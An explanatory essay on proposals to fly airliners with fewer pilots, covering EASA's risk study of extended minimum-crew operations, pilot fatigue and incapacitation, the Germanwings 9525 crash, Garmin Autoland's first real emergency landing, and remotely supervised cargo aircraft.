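Manufacturers have asked for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), which are more limited than single-pilot flight. Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one could sleep during cruise while the other flew alone. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses this idea for EASA, using interviews, a survey of pilots, earlier research and two simulator experiments.

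European guidance already lets a pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The new breaks would last up to 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear what has happened. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, a condition called sleep inertia. One precaution is to keep a newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. Most pilots in one experiment found this hard to do and thought it particularly unrealistic for a captain.

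The other experiment was more encouraging. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether both pilots had been working together or one had been awake for less than three minutes. But few pilots took part, and the pilot who had been resting was already back in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said it was hard to start working as a team again.

Some emergencies leave a sleeping pilot too little time to wake and respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask.

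The pilot left in the cockpit might also fall asleep. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle impairment. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect impairment as well as a second pilot. If a flight attendant checked on the pilot every 15 minutes, the average delay before someone could notice a problem would be seven and a half minutes. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew to make these checks.

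A pilot's sudden, complete collapse is an easier problem than subtle impairment, because an impaired pilot may still be giving the aircraft plausible but wrong commands. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete collapse at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If this is a rate per flight hour, as such figures usually are, a backup system would have to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 collapses to meet the usual standard of one catastrophe in a billion hours. The system would only have to keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot arrived, a narrow task that engineers can test.

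No one has found a replacement for the second pilot's checks on decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. A pilot who is alone for 150 minutes also cannot leave the controls to use the toilet, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. This is weaker than a finding that one pilot would be less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to install, so the study could not estimate how much those systems would improve safety. But manufacturers have to show that their proposal is safe, and withholding the details did not help them.

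*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. The agency now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology, such as alertness monitoring, for use with two pilots first. Airlines could then learn how often the equipment misses a drowsy pilot while a second pilot is still there to notice. *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* (Dubois) suggests that Airbus's advanced automation project, Dragonfly, may stay at the research stage for years. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) cautions that the pressure for smaller crews remains.

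### What each side stands to gain

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of extended minimum-crew operations, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argues that pilots could organise their time better and get more rest. Airlines usually put three or four pilots on very long flights so that they can take turns resting. If two pilots must always be at the controls during ten hours of cruise, a crew of three can each rest for 3 hours and 20 minutes. Two pilots who took turns flying alone could each rest for five hours, minus the time needed for waking up and briefings.

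Rutten and colleagues expect that flying with one fewer pilot would save airlines pay only if regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to. Under the present limits, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and get little back. The business case therefore seems to depend on a further rule change that the safety study did not assess.

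Unions object that the saving would come from removing a backup. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign by pilots' unions for two pilots on every flight deck. "One pilot means no backup," said Sara Nelson, who leads a US flight attendants' union, in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The simulator evidence largely supports the unions for present cockpits. They also have jobs to protect, and a machine that could replace the second pilot would threaten those jobs however safe it was. In 1981 some of the same unions' predictions about losing a crew member proved too pessimistic, though that change still left each pilot with a colleague.

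Both sides can use the evidence on fatigue. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 77% of pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. A manufacturer could argue that these pilots need proper breaks in a bed, while a union could reply that a pilot who dozes off needs somebody in the next seat. The true share could be lower, because the association represents pilots and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer.

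On 29 September 2026, the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, smaller jets designed for two pilots (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The exemptions were 40 years old and covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500*). The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) links the decision to fatal accidents and widespread violations of the exemptions' conditions. Those violations make it hard to tell how safe single-pilot flight would have been if everyone had followed the rules, but regulators have to judge an arrangement by how people actually use it.

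### Germanwings 9525

People who argue for keeping pilots in control usually assume that the pilots want to land safely. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit for a few minutes. The first officer locked the door and changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The first officer had a severe depressive illness and had hidden it from the airline.

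The captain tried to break down the door but could not get back in. Airlines had installed reinforced doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001 to keep attackers out of the cockpit, but this one kept the captain from reaching the attacker inside. Sixteen months earlier, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out the first officer and deliberately crashed, killing all 33 people on board.

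Human authority carries the risk of deaths like these, because a person who can overrule the machine to save an aircraft can also do so to destroy one. Software could have rejected a target altitude below the surrounding mountains without hindering any honest pilot. But the first officer could then have disconnected the autopilot and dived by hand. To prevent that, a computer would need the power to overrule pilots throughout the flight, including when its own data were wrong, as they were on Qantas 72. If staff on the ground could take control instead, they or anyone who broke into the radio link could do the same harm.

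After the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines always keep two authorised people in the cockpit. The following year, it let airlines choose other safeguards if they assessed the risk. A flight attendant in the cockpit can open the door and may deter an attack, but might not be able to stop one. Extended minimum-crew operations would increase this risk because they would leave a pilot alone for more than two hours at a time instead of a few minutes.

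### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Emergency automation has more to offer on small aircraft, which often have no second pilot. The National Research Council noted in 2014 that US airlines had gone three years without a death, while accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, killed 432 people in 2012 alone. Most general aviation flights have one pilot. When the pilot of a King Air C90A suffered a fatal cardiac arrest in 2024, a passenger had to land the aircraft and did so safely, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026).

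Garmin designed Autoland for such cases. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for too long or the cabin loses pressure. The system looks for an airport within range, using factors such as weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. It flies there while broadcasting its intentions by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

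Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one real emergency activation of Autoland since regulators first certified it in 2020. It happened on 20 December 2025, in a King Air B200 that had taken off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed the aircraft there safely.

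Autoland's radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation", but both pilots were conscious and able to fly. They decided to leave the system on, and their reasons were sound: they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also mentioned the system's "all-or-nothing" design, which apparently made it difficult to use only some of its functions. The pilots watched the system closely while it flew and were ready to take over.

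The false announcement shows the limits of a system with a fixed list of triggers. A loss of cabin pressure can make a pilot unconscious, so it makes sense to treat it as a sign of possible incapacitation. Autoland could not detect that these pilots were well, so it announced the emergency its designers had planned for. This did little harm, because controllers cleared the airport for the aircraft anyway.

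A single success in an emergency is weak evidence by itself. Garmin's tests and the certification are stronger evidence, and they were possible because engineers could specify the whole job in advance, which was to find a suitable runway and land a working aircraft on it. The engineers had anticipated this kind of emergency when they built the system, even though it is rare for any one pilot.

### Four kinds of event that may still need pilots

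In their report for the FAA, Sarter and colleagues expect aviation to still need pilots for four kinds of event: hidden structural weaknesses that suddenly give way, software faults, problems that designers didn't plan for, and floods of alerts. The Colorado emergency was none of these. Autoland had a working aircraft, believable data and one clear goal.

The four kinds are not equally good reasons to keep pilots. Floods of alerts are the weakest reason, because machines produce the alerts and engineers can program machines to group them by cause. Pilots are also not reliably good at handling them. The crew of Qantas 32 had plenty of time and managed a long list of messages well, but multiple false warnings made the problem much harder for the crew of Lion Air 610.

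Software faults are a better reason, since a program may be unable to detect its own errors. An independent second program can catch some of them, but not those caused by a false assumption that both programs share. A pilot can help only if the faulty software leaves the controls usable.

Hidden structural weaknesses are even harder for machines such as Autoland to handle. The fan disk that broke apart on United 232 had a crack that inspectors had missed. NASA later wrote software for steering with the engines, but the next crack may damage something else. Problems that nobody planned for include every other case of this sort, so expecting them to need pilots is close to restating the second premise.

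These categories also describe causes rather than functions, so a designer cannot use them to decide which tasks to reserve for people. They do support keeping someone on board who has broad skills and access to as many of the controls as possible.

### Cargo aircraft with nobody on board

Thomas Edwards, then director of aeronautics at NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether one pilot is "a logical stepping stone on the way to zero pilots", according to ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), a British industry paper. Some cargo companies hope to skip the one-pilot stage. In November 2023, the Californian company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft that carriers use for small freight, with nobody on board. A pilot supervised the flight, which lasted about 12 minutes, from a control centre 50 miles away.

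Cargo is a natural place to start flying without pilots because a crash would kill no one on board, though people on the ground and in other aircraft would still be at risk. Unions worry that cargo will set a precedent. *Single-pilot airline operations* discusses a US legislative proposal for research on cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with remote and computer assistance, and predicts that such a change would clear the way for large single-pilot passenger aircraft. Congress left the proposal out of its 2018 aviation law.

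The remote pilot of an aircraft like Reliable's Caravan can choose a new route, height or destination and talk to air traffic controllers, while the automation taxis, takes off, flies and lands. The FAA proposed an even smaller role in August 2025, in draft rules for uncrewed aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds that fly beyond their operators' sight. A "flight coordinator" would watch the flight and could intervene with simple commands, but would not fly by hand.

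Delay is one reason to leave the flying to software rather than a remote pilot. A signal relayed by a satellite 22,000 miles above the equator takes about a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, and the reply takes just as long. That half-second hardly matters when a pilot is choosing an airport, but it makes hand-flying in gusts near a runway much harder. A remote pilot also cannot feel a vibration or smell smoke, and has to rely on whatever the sensors transmit.

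A remote pilot might supervise several aircraft and give one of them full attention when needed. Bainbridge's objection suggests that such a person would know too little about the flight to help, but experiments at NASA Ames give some reason for optimism. Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* reports that ground operators with good displays could start assisting a pilot even if they had known little about the flight beforehand. The experiments found no evidence that this lack of knowledge increased the operators' workload. However, the operators were helping a pilot on board who could explain the problem and keep flying, and an uncrewed aircraft has no such pilot.

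If the link fails, the remote pilot can no longer decide anything about the flight. The aircraft follows a plan that people stored before departure, which may be to continue to its destination, circle while trying to regain contact, or land somewhere else. Its transponder can send code 7400 to alert controllers that the link is down. Controllers need to know the stored plan because they cannot redirect the aircraft and must move others out of its way.

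A lost link on an otherwise normal flight is therefore a known emergency, much like the ones Autoland handles. The danger is greater if the link fails during a novel event. Suppose such events happen on 1 flight in 10,000 and the link is down 0.1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on 1 flight in 10 million. But an electrical fire or a burst engine can also damage the radios. If 10% of novel events cut the link, the two coincide on 1 flight in 100,000, a hundred times as often. Separate radios, antennas and power supplies would reduce this risk. Operators can also route cargo flights over sea or empty land, so that an aircraft nobody can reach is less likely to hit anyone.
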